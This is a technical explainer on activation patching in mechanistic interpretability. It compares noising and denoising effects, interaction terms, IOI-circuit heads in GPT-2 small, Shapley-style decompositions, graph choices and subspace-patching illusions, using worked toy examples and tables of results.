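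Some well-known results fit neither definition. The original IOI study knocked out heads by replacing their activations with averages. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces those averages, so the knockouts have no corresponding PIE or INT. In their own measurements of the same heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a separate corrupted prompt for each clean one.

### Interaction as curvature

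The residual stream only adds, and addition by itself causes no interaction. The interaction comes from what later components do with the sum.

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ(z) be the score as a function of the residual stream z just after the component has written to it. The four runs give z four values, which are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. PIE is the change in score along one of the two sides in the direction δ_M, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as we move across the parallelogram in the direction δ_B. A second derivative measures this kind of change, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

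INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. This gives a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The largest curvature is the greatest size that the second derivative reaches in any direction. In the toy network, z = f0(x) + x and Ψ(z) = z² + z, so the second derivative of Ψ is 2 everywhere. The component changes by 2 and the bypass by 1, so INT is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, as before.

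The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, as it is in transformers built from softmax, layer normalisation and common activation functions such as GELU. The function min(r + h, 1) has a sharp corner, so the formula doesn't apply to it, though its INT is still well defined.

INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add up throughout the parallelogram. A linear Ψ satisfies this condition, but so do some nonlinear ones. For example, h² + r² is curved in both variables but has no interaction, because changing one variable doesn't affect the slope in the other.

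To test how INT grows with distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six IOI heads and moved each one's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same. The results for individual heads also fit the formula's dependence on curvature. Of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the three in the final layer have the smallest interactions, between 0.002 and 0.021. Only one MLP and a final normalisation come after these heads, so there is little nonlinear computation left to produce an interaction.

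### How much the rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the ranking of attention heads by NIE with their ranking by PIE. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. They also patched every head exactly instead of estimating with gradients, so approximation error does not explain the gaps. In GPT-2 small the results were:

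| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, symmetric | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, pABC | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The agreement was sometimes much worse in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with pABC prompts in GPT-2 Medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

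Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning, since similar prompts should produce small changes in the component and its bypass. Earlier advice from Heimersheim and Nanda fits this explanation. They recommend narrow prompt changes for exploration, partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. But the number of words that change is a poor guide to similarity. Greater-Than prompts ask the model to complete "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", and the corrupted version changes only "17" to "01". This edit is as small as the one in subject-verb agreement, yet the correlation is about half as high. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is, and a researcher has to measure both effects to find out.

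A rank correlation also gives every head equal weight. Most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter little for any one task, so part of the disagreement may come from how the two methods order heads that nobody would put in a circuit. But the disagreement also affects important heads, such as those in the IOI circuit.

### What the IOI heads show

The table gives the averages for eight heads, in units of logit difference. The ranks are out of 144, and rounding accounts for discrepancies of 0.001.

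| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
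| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues find three patterns. The first is a negative INT, which they call backup compensation. All three Name Movers have it, as do the four backup heads that behave most like them. A Name Mover's clean output points towards "Mary", so adding it to a corrupted run raises Mary's score whatever the rest of the model is doing. In the clean run, other heads can supply the same answer, so removing one Name Mover has little effect. Noising head 9.6 (replacing its output in a clean run) even improves the logit difference by 0.473, so ranking by NIE puts this head third from last, although it is one of the circuit's main copying heads.

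These results are more extreme than Heimersheim and Nanda expected. They cited a finding that backup components restore about 70 per cent of what a removed component contributed, and concluded that the original component would usually still be visible. Head 9.9's NIE is 11 per cent of its PIE, and head 9.6's NIE is negative.

The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads show the second pattern, a positive INT with a PIE near zero. The S-Inhibition heads are similar, though their PIE goes up to 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads process a repeated name, and a pABC prompt has none. The score adds to the problem because it compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name is in the corrupted prompt. A signal that steers the Name Movers from one name to another therefore has no relevant name to steer them towards. These heads can only affect the score when the clean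 names are present, so nearly all their effect is interaction.

The two Negative Name Movers show the third pattern, a negative PIE with a positive INT. They lower the right answer's score in both directions of patching, but by less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

The patterns follow the classes well but not perfectly. Three of the eight Backup Name Movers do not have a negative INT, though the original study had already found this class to be mixed. PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. The sign of INT is therefore a useful clue to a head's role in this task, but it doesn't establish the role on its own. It also doesn't show which other component the head interacts with. Identifying that component requires patching several components together.

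### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers can check a circuit-finding method on models whose circuits they already know, such as those made by Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, INT was smaller than 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

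This follows from the way Tracr keeps variables in separate subspaces. INT can be nonzero only if an operation uses both the patched component and something else that the input change affects, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise, the two effects add.

In about three quarters of these programs, then, noising and denoising give the same answer, so a method that ranks components by either one would get the same score. A high score shows that a method can recover a circuit when effects are additive, but it is not evidence that the method would find head 9.6 in GPT-2 small. The 30 programs with some interaction would be a better test of that.

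### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between noising and denoising two years earlier, in terms of logic gates. Suppose component C requires both A and B (an AND gate). Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If C requires only one of the two (an OR gate), denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising only one does nothing because the other still works. The AND gate is the case rh, with an INT of 1, and the OR gate is the case min(r + h, 1), with an INT of −1.

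They also gave an example of an AND gate in a small imagined model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean output is not enough without a clean "Peace", but the neuron's clean output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Denoising therefore tends to favour late components, which may help explain why the Name Movers rank highest by PIE.

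Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this account into a method for classifying edges that enter the same component. They added a third gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes separately. Noising finds all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but can miss edges of OR gates, while denoising finds all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but can miss edges of AND gates. They therefore run a circuit-finding method with both noising and denoising. An edge that only noising finds is an AND edge, one that only denoising finds is an OR edge, and one that both find is an ADDER edge.

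The account also explains why circuits found by noising can vary from run to run. A search that removes edges one at a time discards whichever edge of an OR gate it tests first, because the other still works. It then keeps the remaining edge, so the resulting circuit depends on the search order. Gradient methods can miss both edges, because the score is flat at the clean input when either edge alone is sufficient.

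Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two edges from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. In the parts of the circuit they mapped, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, and AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. Using both directions also made the circuits more stable. With Edge Pruning, 1,000-edge IOI circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 more edges under noising alone than with both directions.

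The gates are a simplification, though, because the method labels edges using a threshold for whether they matter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if one direction returns a longer list of edges than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabelled. They therefore make the lists equally long, but that length may not be right for either. The proportions of the three gates also changed with the search method, which suggests that they partly reflect the method and not just the model. The combined circuit was not noticeably better at reproducing the model's behaviour than one found by noising alone.

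INT keeps information that the gate labels lose. With the score 2h + r + 3rh, both directions would find the component, so the method would label it an ADDER, although the interaction term 3rh makes up half of the total effect. The Negative Name Movers don't fit an AND or OR gate, because both directions detect them and they work against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that two heads can have the same sign of INT for different reasons, so a positive INT does not prove that there is an AND gate.

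### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Removing INT makes it simpler to explain a model in parts, because each part then has an effect of its own. An effect that depends on everything else is also hard to carry over to another prompt. Denoising removes INT from the measurement of a single component without extra computation, but ranking heads by the resulting PIE leaves out much of the IOI circuit. If we keep the top 26 heads, the size of the known circuit, the list includes only one of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads (head 5.5, in 19th place). Without the other eight, the account would not explain how the model identifies the repeated name.

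Ranking by NIE includes all nine, but the four backup heads that behave like Name Movers drop from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. Combining the two top-26 lists would recover more of the circuit but would also include more heads that don't belong to it.

Choosing prompts that make INT small can leave relevant components out of the ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using pABC prompts, the rankings by NIE and PIE nearly agreed, but the top 26 by NIE contained none of the four Induction heads. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so patching no longer traces everything involved in detecting the repeat. Agreement between noising and denoising shows that there is little interaction for that pair of prompts, but either ranking may still be incomplete.

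Epidemiologists have had a similar debate. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers often treat the interaction as a nuisance when it describes a real process. Their first example is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is mediated interaction. Radiation that permanently damages the gonads has a pure indirect effect, because the damage can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. The difference matters to doctors because removing the original cause helps only in the first case.

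They also describe clownfish, which are all born male. In each group one male turns female, and she needs one of the remaining males to produce offspring. The males cause the female to exist and must also be present for her to have any effect. An induction head is similar because the repeated name makes it produce its signal, and the signal is useful only if the names are still there for later heads to act on.

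The comparison is limited because the paper's three examples are hypothetical and assume that the exposure never prevents the mediator or the outcome, and that the mediator never prevents the outcome. Under those assumptions, it makes sense to say what share of an effect is due to interaction. But in GPT-2 small, head 9.9's interaction is negative and almost cancels its PIE, so a percentage would be misleading and the separate values are more informative.

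Vaidyanathan and colleagues also favour reporting INT, which takes little extra computation. Every component shares the same clean and corrupted runs, so measuring both effects takes two patched runs per component instead of one. NIE predicts the effect of replacing a component's output while the model processes the clean prompt, so it is the relevant number for deciding whether to disable that component. PIE shows whether the component's output can move the answer without the rest of the clean computation. Head 9.9 does this better than any other head in GPT-2 small, but the model would usually still name Mary if a developer disabled that head.

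## Do the effects of separate paths and components add up?

Researchers who measure several paths often want to say how much of a behaviour each one accounts for. A claim like "a third of the effect goes through this head" makes sense only if the separate effects add up to the total effect, and in a transformer they usually don't.

### Four paths with two different sums

In the toy network with f0(x) = 2x and f1(u) = u², changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 12. We can measure each path's effect by corrupting it alone in the clean run, or by restoring it alone in the corrupted run.

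| Path | Loss when removed from the clean run | Gain when added to the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| input → output | 1 | 1 |
| input → f0 → output | 2 | 2 |
| input → f1 → output | 5 | 1 |
| input → f0 → f1 → output | 8 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **16** | **8** |

Neither sum is 12, because f1 squares its input. On the clean input, f1 receives 2 from f0 and 1 directly from the input, and (2 + 1)² = 4 + 1 + 4. The last 4 is the cross term, which is present only when both paths carry their clean values. The sum of the removal effects includes this term twice, because removing either path eliminates it, and the sum of the addition effects omits it, because neither path produces it alone.

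Dividing each effect by the sum of the effects doesn't turn it into a share of the total effect. The path input → f1 → output makes up an eighth of the sum when the effects come from adding paths, but nearly a third when they come from removing them.

### Switching the paths one after another

We can make the shares add up by starting from the corrupted run and switching the paths to clean values one at a time, leaving each one switched. Each path's share is the change in the output when we switch it. The shares always sum to 12, but they depend on the order. If we switch input → f1 → output before input → f0 → f1 → output, the first path's share is 1 and the second's is 8. If we switch them in the opposite order, those shares become 5 and 4. The path through both boxes therefore accounts for either two thirds or one third of the total effect, and the network gives us no reason to prefer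 either order.

Biostatisticians have the same problem when a treatment has two mediators and the first affects the second, which again gives four paths. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts eight versions of each path's effect, because each of the other three paths can carry its treated or its untreated value. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to pick one version for each path. In general, only 24 of them add up to the total effect, one for each order in which we can switch the four paths from untreated to treated. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 orders.

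In some data the order hardly matters. In the same paper's data on 1,275 Russian men, heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The eight versions of the direct effect ranged from 5.07 to 5.25, and those of the effect through a liver enzyme alone from 2.85 to 3.10. There was little evidence of interactions, and the uncertainty about the total effect (3.89 to 11.37) was far larger than the differences between versions. In the toy network, by contrast, the versions of one path's effect differ by a factor of five.

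### Averaging over the orders

A common response is to average each path's share over all the orders. This average is the path's Shapley value, named after a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In the toy network, input → f1 → output gets 1 in half the orders and 5 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 3. The path through both boxes gets 6, and the remaining paths get 1 and 2, for a total of 12.

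Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, use an OR function to show why averaging helps. Each input gets zero credit if we measure its effect by removing it alone. If we add the inputs one at a time, whichever comes first gets all the credit, so each gets half when we average over both orders. The paper extends this idea to the edges of a causal graph. Its method is the only one that satisfies four rules. One is that the shares across any cut through the graph add up to the total effect, and another is that an edge which never makes a difference gets nothing. A third requires an edge to keep the same share wherever we draw the line between the inputs and the model. To satisfy this rule, the method must leave some orders out of the average.

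*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies Shapley values inside a single attention head. It treats the query, key and value as three players and runs the head with every combination of their clean and corrupted versions. The three Shapley values then sum to the head's total importance.

Averaging makes the shares add up and removes the dependence on any one order, but the split is a convention. In the toy network, it gives each of the two interacting paths half of the cross term, although neither path produces any of it alone. The share of 3 for input → f1 → output doesn't match the result of any single experiment, since removing that path lowers the output by 5 and adding it raises it by 1. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* proposes the same average for its 24 decompositions, but reports no known intuitive interpretation of it with two or more mediators. The paper also recommends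 reporting how much the results vary across decompositions, which seems wise for transformers too.

The shares also depend on the corrupted prompt and on what we count as one player. Suppose an output is 1 only if a, b and c are all present. Each then gets a third of the credit. If we treat a and b as one player, that player and c each get half, so c's share rises even though the network is the same.

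### Measuring what the single effects leave out

Instead of dividing up the interaction, we can report it separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this for noising, which they also call ablation when the aim is to remove a component's contribution. Let Y(C) be the score when we run the clean prompt but give every component in a set C its corrupted output, and let Y(∅) be the score of the clean run. They prove that

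Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers each component M in C, and the second covers every subset T of C with at least two members. The cross-interaction xINT of a pair is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

For a larger set, xINT is the joint effect minus the members' separate effects and the cross-interactions of all smaller subsets. We can also split the joint effect into three sums by replacing each NIE with PIE + INT.

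The formula also works for paths. Removing both paths through f1 from the clean run of the toy network has an effect of 9, while their separate effects sum to 5 + 8 = 13, so their cross-interaction is 9 − 13 = −4.

For a pair of components, xINT is how much one component's NIE changes when we ablate the other. It is −1 for an AND gate and +1 for an OR gate; INT has the opposite sign in each case.

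The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model, but it doesn't imply that the terms are few or small. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million cross-interactions in all. Measuring the pairs isn't always enough either. In an example based on one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a majority vote of five identical components determines the output. Ablating any one or two of them changes nothing, so every NIE and every pairwise xINT is zero. Ablating all five changes the output by 1. The ten sets of three contribute 10 to that effect, the five sets of four contribute −15, and the full set contributes 6.

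Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make a similar point about scores for pairs. Their example has three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, so knowing any two inputs gives no information about the output. Some standard scores assign zero to every pair, which misses the interaction. Others assign each pair 1/4 or −1/4, which makes a three-way interaction look like a set of pairwise ones.

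They suggest recording how much each component helps alone, in its least favourable context and in its most favourable one. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the IOI task and found that Head 9.6, a Name Mover, made the prediction worse in its least favourable context. This fits its negative NIE in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments. Testing every combination is feasible for ten heads but not for 144.

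### Ablating the IOI circuit and everything else

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it. They ablated each group at every token position, using 1,000 pairs of clean and pABC prompts. The table shows the average change in the logit difference.

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit intact** | 0 | −1.44 |
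| **Circuit ablated** | −4.75 | −3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating only the circuit, and did so in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The separate effects of ablating the circuit and ablating the other heads sum to 6.19, but the joint effect is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 after rounding. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

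*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had already found a similar effect for edges. In both the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, knocking out the whole model had less impact than knocking out the proposed circuit. The effect is therefore not limited to one set of prompts or to ablating whole heads.

These results affect how we should read faithfulness scores, which measure how much of a model's behaviour survives when we ablate everything outside a circuit. Here the loss is 1.44. It is the joint noising effect of 118 heads, so it includes all the cross-interactions among them, and it applies only while the circuit is intact. It doesn't show what those heads would do if a developer edited the circuit. (Wang and colleagues reported a smaller loss of 0.46, but they used average activations instead of a paired prompt and treated each token position separately.)

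A small loss can also result from leaving out heads whose effects offset one another. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no Backup or Negative Name Movers. The simpler circuit's score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their preferred circuit's, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation.

They therefore proposed a second test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when we remove the same heads from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but if we remove its heads from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for IOI, removing all 26 heads leaves none in the circuit and 118 in the model, and the logit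 differences of the two are then 1.08 apart. A full test would repeat this for every subset of the circuit, which is why the original study could only sample them.

### Which heads depend on which

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction between each of the four S-Inhibition heads and each of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest was between S-Inhibition head 8.6 and Induction head 5.5. Ablating head 5.5 normally causes a loss of 1.08 logits, but only about 0.58 when head 8.6 has also been ablated. We would expect negative interactions if the earlier heads work partly by sending information to the S-Inhibition heads.

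The Backup Name Movers are less uniform. If they take over from the three Name Movers, their effects should grow when we ablate the Name Movers.

| Backup head | INT | NIE, Name Movers intact | NIE, Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
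| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |

The first four heads gain importance, and head 11.2 changes from hurting the answer to helping it. The other four barely change. Three of them (10.1, 10.10 and 9.0) have the negative INT that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call backup compensation, but they don't seem to compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. Head 11.2 changes most, although its INT is close to zero. A single head's INT is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act as a backup for a particular group.

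The original study may still have labelled the eight heads correctly, because Wang and colleagues selected them by their direct effect on the logits after the knockout, whereas NIE also includes effects through later heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the same heads in groups by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the three Name Movers together lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 that their individual effects would predict, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size roughly added up. Ablating the backups therefore has more than three times as large an effect once the Name Movers are gone. Removing the Name Movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference by 1.11, but it also raised that of the other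 133 heads by 1.17.

Gong and colleagues also prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and individual effects in the intact model, so no score based on these can distinguish them. They measure how much each head's effect grows after a chosen group is removed. This growth reflects the sum of all interactions between the head and the group, so it requires no search through subsets. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to know which group to remove. The figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance, when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

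A positive cross-interaction (xINT) does not always indicate a backup. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have a positive xINT, because ablating the S-Inhibition head makes the Negative Name Mover less harmful. For example, ablating head 8.6 changes the NIE of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. To interpret the sign of xINT, we also need to know whether each head helps or hurts by itself.

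MLPs interact in similar ways. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 MLP (counting from zero) lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects. The first MLP had negative cross-interactions with each of the next three, as we would expect if they use its output.

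The effects sometimes add up. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing three spaced-apart repetitions together increased the prediction error by 96 to 103 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. For three adjacent repetitions, the figure was only 15 to 33 per cent. A researcher can test whether single effects predict a joint effect by removing the whole set once.

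### Paths that cancel

The effects of separate paths can also cancel. For example, if the output is f0(x) + x and f0(x) = −x, the output is always zero. If the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 2, corrupting the direct path changes the output by −3, corrupting the path through f0 changes it by +3, and corrupting both leaves it unchanged. These effects add up exactly, but both paths would rank near the top by effect size, even though the pair would appear unimportant when tested together.

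The result for the pair depends on using the same corrupted input for both paths. If we used 2 for the direct path and 7 for the path through f0, the output would be 2 − 7 = −5, which this network never produces. If we draw the clean input and both corrupted inputs independently from the same distribution, corrupting the two paths with different inputs changes the output as much on average as corrupting only one, so we would not see that the paths cancel.

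Another reason to reuse one corrupted input, according to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is that the result then doesn't depend on how we write the network. We can always replace a component with two that sum to it. If those two receive different corrupted inputs, their outputs may not sum to anything the original component could have produced, so splitting an unimportant component could make it appear important. Reusing one corrupted input avoids this because the sum is still something the original could have produced. Causal scrubbing, a related method for testing explanations, generally uses more distinct inputs.

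Reuse has a drawback, however. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that f0 might have learned to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful on the prompts under study. The joint test would then correctly show that the two paths make no difference on those prompts. But a developer who removed f0 because of that result would let the erased information through to the output.

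## How does the choice of graph change what a path's effect is?

A path is defined only relative to a graph, and the same network can be drawn as many graphs. We saw earlier that using residual stream states as nodes instead of components makes some sets of paths impossible to select. Other ways of drawing the network can create a path, remove it or change the size of its effect without changing the network's outputs.

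### Redrawing without changing the function

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several ways to split a node into smaller ones without changing the model's output on any input. The simplest is to split an attention layer into its heads, whose outputs add up to the layer's output.

We can also divide an activation by token position. In the refined account of induction, first-layer heads may pass on information from the same token. This account needs a graph divided by position, because otherwise a path through a first-layer head also carries information from every earlier token.

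Another option is to project an activation onto a subspace and treat the projection and the remainder as two nodes. The last option is to split the activation into its average over a dataset and its deviation from that average. Changing the prompt can't affect the average, so the path through it is unimportant by definition. Suppose a head's output is always between 9 and 11. Deleting the head changes the stream by about 10, but corrupting it changes the stream by at most 2. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector on an edge with its average, they removed only the deviation.

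Finer graphs quickly require much more computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

A path can matter in one graph and not in an equivalent one. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, d and m, and the rest of the model uses only m, which is also the final output. Changing the prompt moves d from −1 to 1 and leaves m at 0. We can draw the component with d and m as nodes, or with their sum s = d + m and difference r = d − m. In the second graph, the output is (s − r)/2, which equals m.

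| Nodes | Patched path | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| d and m | Through d | 0 |
| d and m | Through m | 0 |
| s and r | Through s | +1 |
| s and r | Through r | −1 |

All four results are correct. Both s and r contain d, and the two copies cancel only if we patch them together. We can't choose between the graphs by patching the whole component, because that sets d, m, s and r all at once.

Some redrawings are easier to reject because they get interventions wrong. In the toy network with f0(x) = 2x and f1(u) = u², f1 outputs 9x², so we could draw it as a function of the input alone. This would delete the path input → f0 → f1 → output, and removing input → f1 → output would then lower the output by 9 instead of 5. The redrawn graph gives the right output for every input, but it wrongly implies that patching f0 leaves f1 unchanged.

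### Normalisation and softmax

Two operations in a transformer each compute a quantity from all their inputs together, so we have to decide whether to let a change along one path alter that quantity.

The first is normalisation, which in a simplified version divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and a later component C reads only the first number. The stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so C receives 3/5 = 0.6. If we remove B's contribution and recompute the length, C receives 3/3 = 1. If we remove B's contribution but freeze the length at 5, C still receives 0.6. B therefore affects C only when we recompute the length, even though B writes nothing to the direction that C reads.

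The second is the softmax in attention, where raising one position's weight lowers the others. Suppose a head gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4 to two positions whose values are 8 and 0, so it outputs 6. The weights are proportional to the exponentiated attention scores, which here are 3 and 1. If a patch to the second position's key raises its exponentiated score from 1 to 5, the weights become 3/8 and 5/8 and the output falls to 3, even though nothing about the first position has changed. With a frozen attention pattern, the output would have stayed at 6.

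Freezing the scale and attention pattern that the model used on this prompt gives a component's contribution under those conditions. Recomputing them after changing that contribution gives the effect of the change. Frozen contributions are useful for dividing one answer among its sources, but a developer who plans to disable a component needs the recomputed effect.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) takes the first approach. Its method, UNPACK, divides every contribution by the standard deviation of the full stream and traces credit from the answer back to the input tokens in a single run. In GPT-2 small, it gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 per cent of IOI prompts. But the paper tests six versions of the method, which divide the credit by different rules. The versions that trace credit through queries, keys and values give each a third by convention,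 without measuring their shares.

Gradients approximate the softmax well only for very small changes in the attention scores. If one position's score puts its attention weight at 0.999, the slope there is about 0.001. Lowering the score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.25, but the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, it raised the ranking of many important queries and keys that ordinary attribution patching had ranked far too low.

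Removing normalisation from the model avoids the choice of how to treat it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, which raised the loss of the largest by only 0.03. Each component's direct effect on the logits could then be calculated exactly. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so most of its error probably comes from other nonlinear operations. The exact values describe the fine-tuned model, which may not use the same paths as the original.

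### Patching a single direction

Dividing an activation into a subspace and a remainder is popular because a model may store a feature, such as the order of two names, as one direction in a much larger activation. To patch a direction v of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, we use

patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

The example with d and m shows how this can mislead. Let act_A = (1, 0) and act_B = (−1, 0), and let v point halfway between the two positive axes. The patched activation is (0, 1), so m is 1, although it is 0 on both prompts.

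Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like d causally disconnected, because it varies with the prompt but nothing later in the model uses it. They call a direction like m dormant, because it hardly affects the output on normal prompts but could if something changed it. A patch along a mixture of the two uses the variation in d to activate m, which changes the output in the intended way through a pathway the model wasn't using.

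They found a case of this in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output, to look for a direction that carries the order of the names in IOI prompts. They searched both the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer, then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders.

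| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

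The MLP direction loses most of its effect when we remove the part that has no effect by itself, as we would expect if the patch activates a dormant pathway. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal, which is better evidence that the model uses it. An MLP has many disconnected directions, meaning directions in its hidden activity that don't affect its output. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 hidden neurons produce an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity are disconnected.

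The problem also affects model editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a fact along one direction is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights, so such an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Choosing a particular number of dimensions doesn't help much, since the longer version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), found an illusion of about the same strength in 100-dimensional subspaces.

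*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this interpretation, and part of the disagreement is about how often dormant pathways matter in practice.

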